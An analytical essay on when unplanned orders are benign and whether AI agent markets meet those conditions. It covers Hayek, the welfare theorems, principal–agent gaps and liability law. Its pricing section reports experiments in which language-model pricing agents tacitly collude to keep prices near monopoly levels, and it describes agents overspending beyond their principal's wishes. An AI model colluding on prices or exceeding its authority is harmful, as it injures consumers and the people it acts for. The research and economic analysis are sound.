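# When decentralized order is benign, and whether AI agent ecosystems meet the conditions

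## What a spontaneous order is and when one counts as benign

A spontaneous order is a regular pattern of behaviour that arises from many separate choices and that nobody designed. Language is a familiar example. People tried out words on one another, some caught on, and over generations these habits became a vocabulary and a grammar. Markets, money, manners and customary law developed in similar ways. The idea goes back to Adam Smith and Adam Ferguson in the eighteenth century, and the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) made it central to his social theory.

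The idea of spontaneous order now also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as buying, bargaining or trading, with little step-by-step human direction. Millions of these agents, each designed by a company, will together form a pattern that nobody designed. Whether people can expect that pattern to serve them depends on why some earlier unplanned orders did.

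In the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek used the Greek words *cosmos* for an order that has grown and *taxis* for an organization that somebody has made, such as an army, a firm or a ministry. An organization has a purpose and runs on commands that tell particular people to do particular things. A grown order has no purpose of its own. It rests on general rules, such as keeping promises and leaving other people's property alone, which people follow while pursuing aims that others need not share or even know about. Hayek thought a grown order could handle far more complexity. According to an essay on the economics site Econlib, he reasoned that a made order can hold only what its designer can grasp, while a market draws on what countless people know about their own circumstances, much of which they could not write down.

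Spontaneous orders and organizations can contain each other, and most of the big participants in a market economy are organizations. The Econlib essay counts an order as spontaneous only if no coordinator arranges the whole. A committee's report does not qualify, even though it may be a compromise that no member wanted, because the members reached it by an agreed procedure. By this standard, many of the places where AI agents meet are mixed. Prices and habits form there without anyone designing them, but they form around a ranking rule and a checkout protocol that somebody wrote. Hayek allowed for such cases, holding that a spontaneous order could rest on rules that people had made deliberately.

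### Emergence has no built-in direction

Hayek's best-known illustration of a working market, from "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), concerns tin. When a source of supply fails or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. Manufacturers across the world then use less tin or switch to substitutes, only to keep their own costs down and without needing to learn why the price rose.

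In a bank run, depositors trying to protect their own savings can together destroy a bank that could have paid everyone in full. Suppose 100 people have each deposited £100, and the bank has lent out the whole £10,000. The loans will repay £11,000 in a year but would fetch only 70% of their face value in a hurried sale today. Each depositor can take £100 now or wait a year for £110, which the bank can pay if everyone waits. But if 18 people withdraw, the bank must sell loans with a face value of about £2,570 to pay them, and the other 82 can then expect slightly less than £100 each. Withdrawing is now the sensible choice for each of them, and every further withdrawal leaves less for those who wait. After 70 withdrawals, the bank has nothing left.

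Traffic jams can also form without anyone planning them. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track about 230 metres round and asked the drivers to cruise at a steady speed. There was no junction, bottleneck or accident. Small differences in spacing grew as drivers braked in response to the car ahead, until some cars stopped and the jam moved backwards around the ring. An arms race can form between just two wary states. Each is safer armed than unarmed whatever the other does, so both arm, and they end up poorer and no more secure than before.

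All four patterns are regular, nobody designed them, and the people in them respond reasonably to what they can see. The tin market therefore helps and the bank run hurts because of their settings, not because of people's motives. Government deposit insurance can stop a run among the same nervous, self-interested savers, because depositors who are sure of getting their money back have no reason to hurry. A background condition is a feature of the setting, rather than of any participant's motives, on which a benign outcome depends.

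Even the tin market is less stable than Hayek suggests. In a VoxEU column based on a 2017 paper, the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept his picture of prices as messages, but argue that prices can destabilize a market because they are informative. When a price rises, traders infer that somebody well informed has learned of a shortage, so they buy and hoard in the hope of a further rise. Their buying raises the price again, which other traders take as more news. If the buyers have borrowed heavily, a modest disappointment can then force them all to sell at once at fire-sale prices. On this reading, Hayek tacitly assumed that profit-seeking would stabilize the market on average. Bowles, Kirman and Sethi think it sometimes does the opposite, so they accept his economics but deny that his free-market politics follows from it.

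### Three tests

The word "benign" can mean three different things. One is efficiency, by which economists usually mean Pareto efficiency. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, however unequal the distribution. If one household owns all the grain in a valley and wants to keep it, any transfer would make that household worse off, so the allocation is efficient even if the neighbours starve.

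Another condition is stability, which here means recovery from ordinary shocks such as a poor harvest, a bankrupt supplier or a false rumour. No order survives everything, and it would be unfair to hold markets to a standard that nobody applies to governments.

The last is benefit to the people affected, compared with how they would fare without the order. These people include outsiders, such as villagers downstream of a dye works who never bought or sold any cloth. Almost any market in medicines is better than having no medicines, so a more demanding test is to compare it with another arrangement that people could actually have had. Where an order helps some people and harms others, somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses, because no definition can settle that question.

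An unplanned order counts as benign when it leaves the people affected better off than they would be without it and recovers from ordinary shocks. It does not have to be efficient, because real markets always leave some waste, and people can still gain a great deal from them.

Foot-binding in China passed one of these tests, stability, but failed another because it crippled women. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained it in 1996 as a convention of the marriage market. Families bound their daughters' feet because the families of suitable husbands expected it, and parents who stopped on their own would have spoiled a daughter's prospects. No ruler designed the custom, yet it lasted for about a thousand years, through wars and changes of dynasty. It gave way within roughly a generation once parents formed associations whose members pledged both to leave their daughters' feet unbound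 and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet. In a case like this, stability is part of the harm, because it keeps people in a custom that most of them might gladly drop.

### The background conditions

Nine conditions recur in the literature on why some unplanned orders turn out well.

1. Rights and enforceable rules settle what belongs to whom, hold people to their contracts and make them pay for damage.
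2. Exit, the ability to leave a trading partner, platform or set of rules at a bearable cost, drains custom from those who treat people badly.
3. Price feedback carries news of scarcity and of changing wants to people who can act on it.
4. Profit and loss shift resources towards those who serve others well and away from those who err.
5. Slow evolution of rules gives harmful customs time to show their effects before everyone has adopted them.
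6. Trust, with the moral restraint behind it, keeps people honest where no court or contract could catch them out.
7. A moderate speed of adjustment leaves time to notice a mistake and correct it before the next one lands on top of it.
8. Independent judgment lets the errors of different participants cancel out.
9. Loose coupling means that a failure in one part of the system reaches the other parts weakly, or late.

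Hayek is the main source for four of these: general rules, prices, profit and loss, and the slow evolution of rules (he thought groups with workable rules grew and other groups copied them). The economist Albert Hirschman named exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). In the 1970s, the economist Kenneth Arrow stressed the importance of trust. The sociologist Charles Perrow stressed the importance of coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of industrial disasters. The worries about speed and independent judgment come largely from economists who study bubbles and herding, and Bowles, Kirman and Sethi use that work to show what Hayek's account leaves out.

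Hardly any of these writers called a condition strictly necessary. Hayek came closest when he argued that regular behaviour does not guarantee an order. If everyone followed the rule of attacking, or fleeing from, any stranger on sight, there would be no society. But he also said that the case for competition never depended on its being perfect. The Econlib essay lists property rights, freedom of contract and exchange, the rule of law and a moral code that legitimises them, but only as features of the environment in which a market order does best. It concedes that economists dispute how close to optimal such orders come.

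The same essay also gives a reason to doubt that private property in particular is indispensable. It cites Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who documented communities that managed shared pastures, fisheries and groundwater for long periods without dividing them up or handing them to the state. Her work supports the essay's point a little less than the essay suggests, because she also recorded failures, and in many of her successes the villagers met, argued and voted on their rules, which is not spontaneous order by the essay's own treatment of committees. Her cases do show that enforceable rules can take several forms.

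So it seems best to treat rules of some kind as close to necessary, and the other conditions as matters of degree that can partly substitute for one another. For example, deposit insurance makes it much less dangerous for savers to copy each other, even though it doesn't make them think independently. So an AI agent ecosystem that lacks one condition may still be benign, because something else may serve the same purpose.

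### Principals, agents and what AI agents do at the end of 2026

The classic accounts of these conditions concern people who act for themselves or who hire other people. When one person or firm acts for another, economists call the first the agent and the second the principal. Delegation saves the principal time and provides skill, but the agent may pursue something other than what the principal wants. An estate agent on commission, for example, wants a quick sale, while the seller wants a high price. This difference is the delegation gap. Pay, reputation and the threat of a lawsuit help to narrow it for human agents. An AI agent has no salary to lose, and its gap comes instead from a vague instruction, training that rewarded something slightly different from the task, or a provider with its own reasons to favour certain shops.

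The gap matters for all three tests. In Hayek's account, prices convey what people want, but only to the extent that bids reflect it. If agents make the bids, a market could clear smoothly at the prices they bid and still leave their principals worse off.

So far AI systems mostly make recommendations. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites through links from AI services were 91% higher on Cyber Monday, 30 November, than a year earlier. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, compared with 17% more often in 2025. Some of that difference may arise because a shopper who asks a chatbot about a particular coffee machine has probably half decided to buy one. The pattern is similar in personal finance. Research by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial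 firms, found that 16% of consumers use AI to support their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare, and that consumers are less willing to use AI the more autonomy it has.

An agent's recommendation can still decide the outcome when a human makes the final choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because the choice was random, the agent's better judgment cannot explain the agreement. The analysts were working on data, not shopping, but the result is a reason not to count every purchase that ends with a human click as a human choice.

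AI agents make few purchases so far, but they buy from many retailers. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects several estimates for the weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Ndidi Oteh, head of the consultancy Accenture's marketing business, said that agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases, and the payments company Adyen put them below 0.5% of the transactions it processed. The fraud-prevention firm Accertify found agent orders at 55% of the online retailers in its Black Friday sample. Oteh expects agents' share to reach about 10% by next Cyber Monday, but consumers may not be ready. In an Accenture survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries, 74% would trust a personal AI agent over their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping.

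Growth from this small base is very fast. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, counts only orders that an agent itself placed with merchants in Forter's network. It reports 197 times as many in the holiday week as in the previous peak season. Three products, Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, placed 90% of the agent orders in the last week of November. Muse, which Meta had introduced only in September, accounted for more than half.

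Financial firms give AI agents little autonomy. The most careful count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered detailed questions about agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports their answers. About 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. At 46% of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules, and at 22% they had conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain steps. Only 2%, about two of the 105, had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the most sensitive jobs, such as executing trades or initiating payments. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported,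 but reports from the largest trading houses are consistent with them. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

Outside finance, the lead may be longer. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders surveyed by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics said agents in their organizations could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. The 41% and the 2% do not measure the same thing, because "make or approve" is looser than the British regulators' "broad autonomy". EY also advises companies on such controls.

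Firms can depend heavily on outside suppliers even when their AI systems have little autonomy. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that shared technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

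## The welfare theorems: what they assume and where AI agents depart from it

The fundamental theorems of welfare economics make precise the idea that markets serve the people in them. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved both theorems in the early 1950s for an idealized economy in which everybody trades at the same prices and nobody plans the outcome. According to the first theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. According to the second, a society can reach any Pareto efficient allocation through markets if it first redistributes wealth in the right way.

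No real economy meets the assumptions of either theorem. But the proof of the first theorem is short and shows how each assumption is used, and therefore what may go wrong when AI agents violate one.

### The two theorems in symbols

Take an economy with a fixed stock of goods. Person i starts with a bundle eᵢ, which lists how much she owns of each good, and trades it for another bundle xᵢ. Each good has one price, and p · xᵢ is the total cost of her bundle at those prices. The prices p and the bundles x form a competitive equilibrium if two things are true:

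- Each person's xᵢ is the best bundle, by her own preferences, among all those that cost no more than p · eᵢ, which is what her starting bundle is worth.
- Markets clear, so that Σxᵢ = Σeᵢ.

The first theorem assumes that preferences are "locally nonsatiated", which means that for any bundle, there is a better one very close to it. If prices p and allocation x form a competitive equilibrium among people with such preferences, no other division y of the same goods (Σyᵢ = Σeᵢ) is at least as good as x for everyone and better for someone.

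For the second theorem, let x be any Pareto efficient allocation in which everyone has some of every good. Suppose preferences are also continuous and convex, where convex means that a person likes a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. Then there are prices p, and transfers tᵢ that add up to zero, such that x is a competitive equilibrium when each person i has p · eᵢ + tᵢ to spend.

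In an economy with firms, the second theorem needs production to be convex too, which rules out economies of scale. The AI industry doesn't meet this condition, because training a large model costs a lot before the first sale, while each further use costs little. A firm that charged only the cost of one more use would never recover what it spent on training.

### Proving the first theorem

Suppose the theorem is false. Then for some competitive equilibrium, another division y of the same goods leaves nobody worse off and makes at least one person, Ann, better off.

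1. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she had to spend: p · y_Ann > p · e_Ann. If she could have afforded it, she would have bought it. Most of the assumptions enter at this line. Markets are complete, so everything in the new bundle that matters to Ann was on sale at a price. There are no externalities, so her gain comes from her own bundle and not from, say, a neighbour's factory closing down. Ann is a price-taker, so she chose as if her own trades could not move prices. And Ann did the choosing herself.
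2. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they had to spend: p · yᵢ ≥ p · eᵢ. Suppose Ben's cost less. Because he always wants a little more, some bundle close to it would be better still, and he could have afforded that one too. He would then have bought it in the first place. This is where local nonsatiation enters.
3. Adding up over everybody, the new bundles cost more in total than the starting bundles: Σ p · yᵢ > Σ p · eᵢ.
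4. But y only rearranges the goods that exist. Since Σyᵢ = Σeᵢ, the two totals must be equal. This contradicts line 3, so there is no such y.

If the economy includes firms, the last line also uses the fact that they choose the production plan worth the most at the going prices.

Line 1 can fail when a seller has market power. She knows that selling more will lower the price, so she holds back some of her stock and forgoes trades she would like at the going price. She could therefore have afforded a bundle she prefers to her own, and the proof fails. The market may still be efficient, because the theorem's assumptions are sufficient for efficiency but not necessary. When one of them fails, the theorem no longer applies, and one has to examine the particular case.

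### What the theorems leave out

The first theorem does not address fairness. An outcome in which one household keeps all the grain can still be efficient. Under the second theorem, a government could redistribute wealth and then let the market work, but only if the transfers do not depend on anything that people do. A tax on earnings fails this condition because it changes how much people work, which creates inefficiency. A tax on the ability to earn would require the government to know what each person could have earned.

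The first theorem also assumes that the economy is already in equilibrium, without explaining how it gets there. In the traditional story, an auctioneer raises the price of whatever is scarce and lowers the price of whatever is in surplus, and nobody trades until every market clears. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed a three-good economy in which this procedure makes prices circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

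*A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) extends both welfare theorems to a group of AI agents under a central program, but it still needs a separate assumption to get convergence: that every round of adjustment shrinks the distance to equilibrium. The central program is also the model's only consumer, so the model does not apply to agents that work for people with conflicting wants.

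### Imperfect information and the second best

The proof also assumes that buyers know what they are buying and can insure against every risk. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that competitive markets are generally inefficient when information is imperfect or some markets are missing. Even a government that knew no more than the traders could find taxes and subsidies that would make everyone better off.

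Fire insurance illustrates why. An insurer cannot see how careful each household is, so insured households take less care, and their fires raise everybody's premium. No household takes account of its effect on the others' premiums. A small subsidy for smoke alarms, funded by a small tax on all households, could leave every household better off. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that such improvements exist, but not that real governments would find them.

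The result applies fairly strongly to AI agents because their quality is hard to observe. A principal can see what her agent bought, but usually not the better offers it passed over.

Repairing whichever assumption is easiest to fix may not help, as Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained in 1956. Their general theory of the second best holds that if one condition for efficiency fails and cannot be restored, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer desirable.

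Suppose a single factory makes a chemical at a cost of £2 a tonne, and each tonne does £4 of damage to a river. At a price of £10 nobody buys, and each £1 off the price sells one more tonne. The factory earns most by selling 4 tonnes at £6. This is also the best amount for society, because £6 is the full cost of a tonne once the river damage is included. If regulators break up the monopoly but ignore the river, competition drives the price down to £2 and sales up to 8 tonnes. Buyers gain £24, but the owners lose £16 in profit and damage to the river rises by £16. The increase in competition therefore leaves society £8 worse off.

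An AI agent that fixes a violation of one of the theorem's assumptions may make the outcome worse if another is still violated, so it isn't enough to count how many assumptions agents satisfy.

### When the chooser is not the beneficiary

An AI agent that shops for Ann breaks line 1 of the proof, because Ann no longer chooses what she buys. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, distinguish two harms. At given prices, the agent may buy the wrong basket, just as if Ann had made a mistake herself. And if enough agents buy the wrong baskets, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh argue that prices will still reflect what people want if the market is large, so that each consumer has little effect on prices, and if the agents' mistakes are independent of one another and average to zero.

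Suppose 10,000 households share equally in a harvest of 10,000 crates of apples and 10,000 crates of pears. Every household wants to spend half its money on each fruit. Total spending on apples then equals total spending on pears, and since the supplies are also equal, a crate of apples costs the same as a crate of pears.

If every household now uses a shopping agent that wrongly spends 60% of its budget on apples and 40% on pears, the relative price of apples rises from 1 to 1.5, because there are equal numbers of apple and pear crates. If each agent instead errs independently, with an even chance of spending 60% or 40% on apples, the errors nearly cancel and the relative price almost always stays between 0.99 and 1.01.

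Independent errors still hurt people. A household whose agent overspends on apples gets 1.2 crates of apples and 0.8 of pears when it wanted one of each. The shared error hurts nobody at first, because every agent makes the same mistake at the same wrong price. The fruit is already picked, so each household still gets one crate of each.

The wrong price does harm once producers respond to it. When apples sell for 1.5 times as much as pears, growers replace pear trees with apple trees. If the land suits both equally well, they continue until the two prices are equal again, at 12,000 crates of apples and 8,000 of pears. Every household then has 1.2 crates of apples and 0.8 of pears. Nothing looks wrong because the prices are equal, but growers now produce the mix of fruit that the agents prefer rather than the mix that the people eating it prefer.

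The loss here is small, equivalent to losing 2% of both fruits on the standard formula for tastes like these. But it grows roughly with the square of the error, so if agents spent 70% on apples, each household's loss would be equivalent to about 8% of both fruits.

The requirement that errors average out to zero looks harder to meet than the requirement of a large market. Hadfield and Koh mention that agents might favour certain marketplaces, or that third parties might manipulate their choices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso (2026) on how platforms and sellers could separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Such errors are unlikely to average out to zero, because someone profits from them. It is also doubtful that errors are independent, since a few products place most of the agent orders in Forter's figures.

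A shared error can help, though, by the logic of the second best. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which agents' mistaken choices change the shape of demand and lead sellers to charge less. Consumers can then gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes. Hadfield and Koh are more worried about production, and cite a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which self-copying machines drive human consumption to zero.

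### Perrier's restatement of the first theorem

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, rewrites the first welfare theorem for an economy in which some participants are AI systems. Perrier first specifies whose welfare counts. The model always counts humans and excludes AI systems that are mere tools or act on someone else's behalf, but it lets a society decide that some AI system has welfare of its own. Perrier does not claim that any current system does.

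A person's welfare in this model depends on her goods, on rights that bear on her autonomy, and on public institutions such as the rules on delegation and liability. The theorem requires each of the following to carry a price, to belong to somebody by prior assignment, or to come under institutional rules:

- every right that affects a person's welfare;
- any delegation gap between an AI delegate and its principal;
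- any power to manipulate people's beliefs, their preferences or their freedom to choose;
- the origin, quality, liability and alignment of whatever people exchange.

If agents also take prices as given and have locally nonsatiated preferences, every equilibrium is efficient among the arrangements possible under the same institutions. The proof applies the same budget argument to a longer list of goods.

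These requirements already contain much of the result. Write W for the principal's welfare and U for the objective that her agent pursues. Where U and W differ, Perrier's definition of equilibrium requires a cost term c such that, within the principal's budget, every bundle that maximizes U − c also maximizes W. An agent facing this cost buys what the principal would have bought for herself, so the proof starts from the assumption that the delegation gap is closed. The theorem gives no method for finding c, and finding it would require knowing a great deal about both the agent's objective and the principal's wants.

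Perrier presents the theorem partly as a diagnostic tool, which is its better use. If a market full of AI agents clears but leaves everyone worse off than they could be, at least one condition on the list must have failed. Perrier accepts that these failures are familiar to economists, since delegation is a principal–agent problem, manipulation is an externality and doubtful quality is an information problem, but argues that AI makes them far more common.

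A smaller result in the same paper is more useful, because it allows for imperfect agents. Let D = U − W be the amount by which the agent overrates a bundle, measured on a common scale such as money. Let b be the affordable bundle that is best for the principal, and a the one that the agent picks. Since the agent picked a, U(a) ≥ U(b). Replacing U with W + D and rearranging gives

W(b) − W(a) ≤ D(a) − D(b).

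If the agent never misjudges the value of an affordable bundle by more than £5, its principal loses at most £10. The worst case is an agent that overrates its own pick by £5 and underrates the best bundle by £5. A slightly wrong objective can therefore cause only a small loss on the purchase. But this bound holds prices fixed, so it does not limit the harm from wrong prices.

### Price-taking and algorithmic collusion

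Sellers are price-takers only if none of them can move the price. A few large sellers can, and they can raise it substantially if they avoid undercutting each other. They may do this by agreement, which is usually illegal, or tacitly, because each has learned that the others retaliate against a price cut.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing software could learn tacit collusion without communicating or being instructed to collude. Each seller in their simulated market set prices by Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, to punish a rival that cut its price, and then to return to the high price. But such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would use them.

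Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a similar market. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote itself plans for later periods. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts asked for maximum long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both. Total profits were close to monopoly level under the prompt that repeated the emphasis on profit. The other prompt, which noted that lower prices sell more, led to lower prices.

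To test what drove the agents' pricing, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

Newer experiments compare several current models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in a market where each unit costs 1.00 to make. The competitive price, at which each seller maximizes its profit given the others' prices, is 1.33, and the monopoly price is 2.05. Price-takers would charge 1.00, so even the competitive benchmark departs from the theorem's assumption of price-taking. The models were the cheapest from each of four companies, with reasoning at its lowest setting, and each mix of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. Lee measured collusion as a share of the extra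 profit that a monopoly would bring, so 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

| Model used by the four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

GPT-5 nano's prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt the sellers and hurt the customers more. Its negative figure therefore does not indicate competition.

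Mixing models did not reliably make markets more competitive. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did alone. The market with one of each model was much more competitive than the average single-model market, but the difference is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Lee made.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more optimistic that variety among agents reduces collusion. In their experiments with agents built on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1, two sellers instructed to care about the long run charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one seller cared only about the present, and to 7% when one had less market data than the other. With three patient sellers it rose to 36%, but it was 11% with four and only 3%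 with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the markup, because the large model led and the small one followed.

The two papers' results differ on how much a larger number of sellers protects against high prices. Four Claude sellers in Lee's market charged over 40% more than the competitive price, while four sellers in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues charged 11% more. The models and market set-ups differ, so the number of sellers alone is not a safe guide to how competitive prices will be.

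How a firm sets up its agent may matter more than any of this. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which two sellers offer identical products and every buyer goes to the cheaper one, which in theory drives the price down almost to cost. When each agent read the full record of both sellers' prices and posted a new price every period, consumers kept only 15% of the gains from trade. They kept 95% when each agent saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, chose the probabilities with which software would pick each price.

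Further tests by Bichler and colleagues, in a market with differentiated products, suggest that the information available to sellers' agents explains most of this gap. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup, as did replacing the full record with a summary. Each test had only five runs, and the results varied widely. Still, they point to a second-best problem, because public prices help shoppers compare but also help sellers' agents follow one another's prices.

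These findings conflict with the stronger claim in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) that reasoning models collude by default, largely regardless of what the firm intends by its prompt. That may be true of prompts, but a firm or a regulator can also change what information an agent sees. Both papers conclude that nobody can rule out collusion by a pricing agent just by inspecting its prompt, and that the agent needs to be tested in a market.

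All of these markets are simulations with a handful of sellers, no new entrants and buyers who follow a formula. The best field evidence is older and concerns simpler software. As Lee recounts, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Together, the simulations and field evidence make price-taking a poor assumption for concentrated markets in which AI agents set the prices. They are much less informative about markets with dozens of sellers.

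### Cheaper search, bargaining and contracts

AI agents could also bring markets closer to the conditions the theorems assume. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that using a market is costly, because somebody has to learn the prices, negotiate, write the contract and check that the other side keeps to it. AI agents can potentially do all of this at very low cost.

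Several of the theorem's assumptions would then become more realistic. Buyers would know more about what is on offer. For example, many people choose phone contracts that don't suit their usage, and phone companies profit from this. An agent that predicted a customer's usage correctly would end that profit. Sellers would have less power over price, because an agent can collect many quotes at once and bargain for as long as it takes. Markets would become more complete, because agents could make some trades that are not worth a person's time. Shahidi and colleagues also expect producers to get better signals. If agents steer demand towards goods that people value, firms gain more from improving their products than from marketing them, which is the reverse of the fruit example.

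Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect of AI agents on welfare as an empirical question, rather than concluding that markets will become efficient. Price differences between sellers persisted after the internet made search easier, though many economists had expected them to disappear. When products differ, easier search can raise prices, because buyers find the version that suits them best and will pay more for it. Firms may also respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare, and agents that cost almost nothing to run can overwhelm employers or sellers with applications and offers. A platform that provides the agent may steer users to serve its own interests.

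The benefit of easy search also depends on the delegation gap. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which AI copies of people search for a partner on their behalf. The copies can search an infinite population with almost no effort, but they represent their originals with small errors. When enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. Shahidi and colleagues make a similar point about house sales. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to tell an agent, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, some of which she has never put into words. Agents should therefore bring the largest gains where people can easily state what they want.

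Easy search may not break up collusion, even though a seller gains more by undercutting its rivals when every shopper will notice. None of the pricing experiments above gave shoppers AI agents, but in the market with identical products that Bichler and colleagues studied, every buyer already found the lowest price at once, which is the best any shopping agent could do. Consumers there still kept only 15% of the gains when the sellers' agents could watch each other's prices.

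## Property, contract and liability when an AI agent is a party

AI agents that can bargain using almost no time or money still need to know who owns what, and the people they deal with need a way to hold someone to the deal. Property, contract and liability law meets these needs in existing markets, but legislators and judges developed it for people and companies, and it only partly fits AI agents.

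### What property and contract do for an unplanned order

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year, and a third would destroy another $3 but earn the rancher $2. If he is liable for the damage, he won't add the third steer, because he would owe the farmer more than he earned from it. If he is not liable, the farmer can offer him $2.50 not to add it, and he does better by accepting. The herd is the same size under either rule because adding the third steer costs the rancher either the damages or the farmer's payment. The farmer is richer if the rancher is liable.

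The two neighbours can strike this bargain only if they know what rights each of them has. Coase insisted that the law must settle those rights before anyone can trade them. Otherwise, whoever is stronger wins a dispute over a field.

This example assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. In practice, a wasteful assignment of rights can persist because bargaining around it costs too much. AI agents might remove much of that cost, but clear law would still be necessary. Coase argued that if bargaining were free, all that would matter, fairness aside, is that rights are well defined and the results of legal action are easy to forecast. Neither is yet true of AI agents.

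Contract law lets strangers rely on a promise. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe a sale in which each side gains 3 if the buyer pays and the seller delivers. If one performs and the other cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so no sale takes place. But if a court makes a cheat pay damages and legal costs, so that both get 2 when only one performs, each does better by performing whatever the other does.

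Communities can also enforce rules without courts. In the 1980s the law professor Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, dealt with straying cattle. Few of them knew the legal rule, and they rarely bargained over it. By custom, owners took responsibility for their animals whatever the law said. Neighbours kept rough mental accounts of damage and favours, and gossiped about people who fell behind. Many of the shared pastures and fisheries that Elinor Ostrom studied had their own monitors, and fines that started small and rose for repeat offenders. But these people knew one another and expected to meet again. Salib and Goldstein point out that Ellickson thought informal rules worked best in small communities, and a market where millions of agents deal with strangers is very different. Informal trust could replace courts there only if agents had some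 substitute for long acquaintance.

### Whose act is it?

Legal enforcement needs a party the victim can identify, assets a court can seize, a sanction that deters, and a decision that comes soon enough to matter.

For ordinary purchases, current law identifies the party fairly well. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can make a valid contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The official commentary treats the program as a tool, so its acts bind whoever uses it. The drafters foresaw software that would learn and act autonomously, and left its treatment to the courts. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants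 who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Treating an agent as a tool becomes harsh on its user when the agent has a lot of discretion. Suppose Ann asks her agent for a coffee machine costing about £200, and it orders one for £2,000. If the agent is a tool, Ann probably owes the money, much as if she had placed the order herself. If a human assistant had placed it, Ann would owe the money only if she had authorized him to spend that much, or had given the shop reason to think she had. Hadfield and Koh note that people increasingly give agents instructions as general as "go make $1 million". It is hard to say what such an instruction doesn't authorize.

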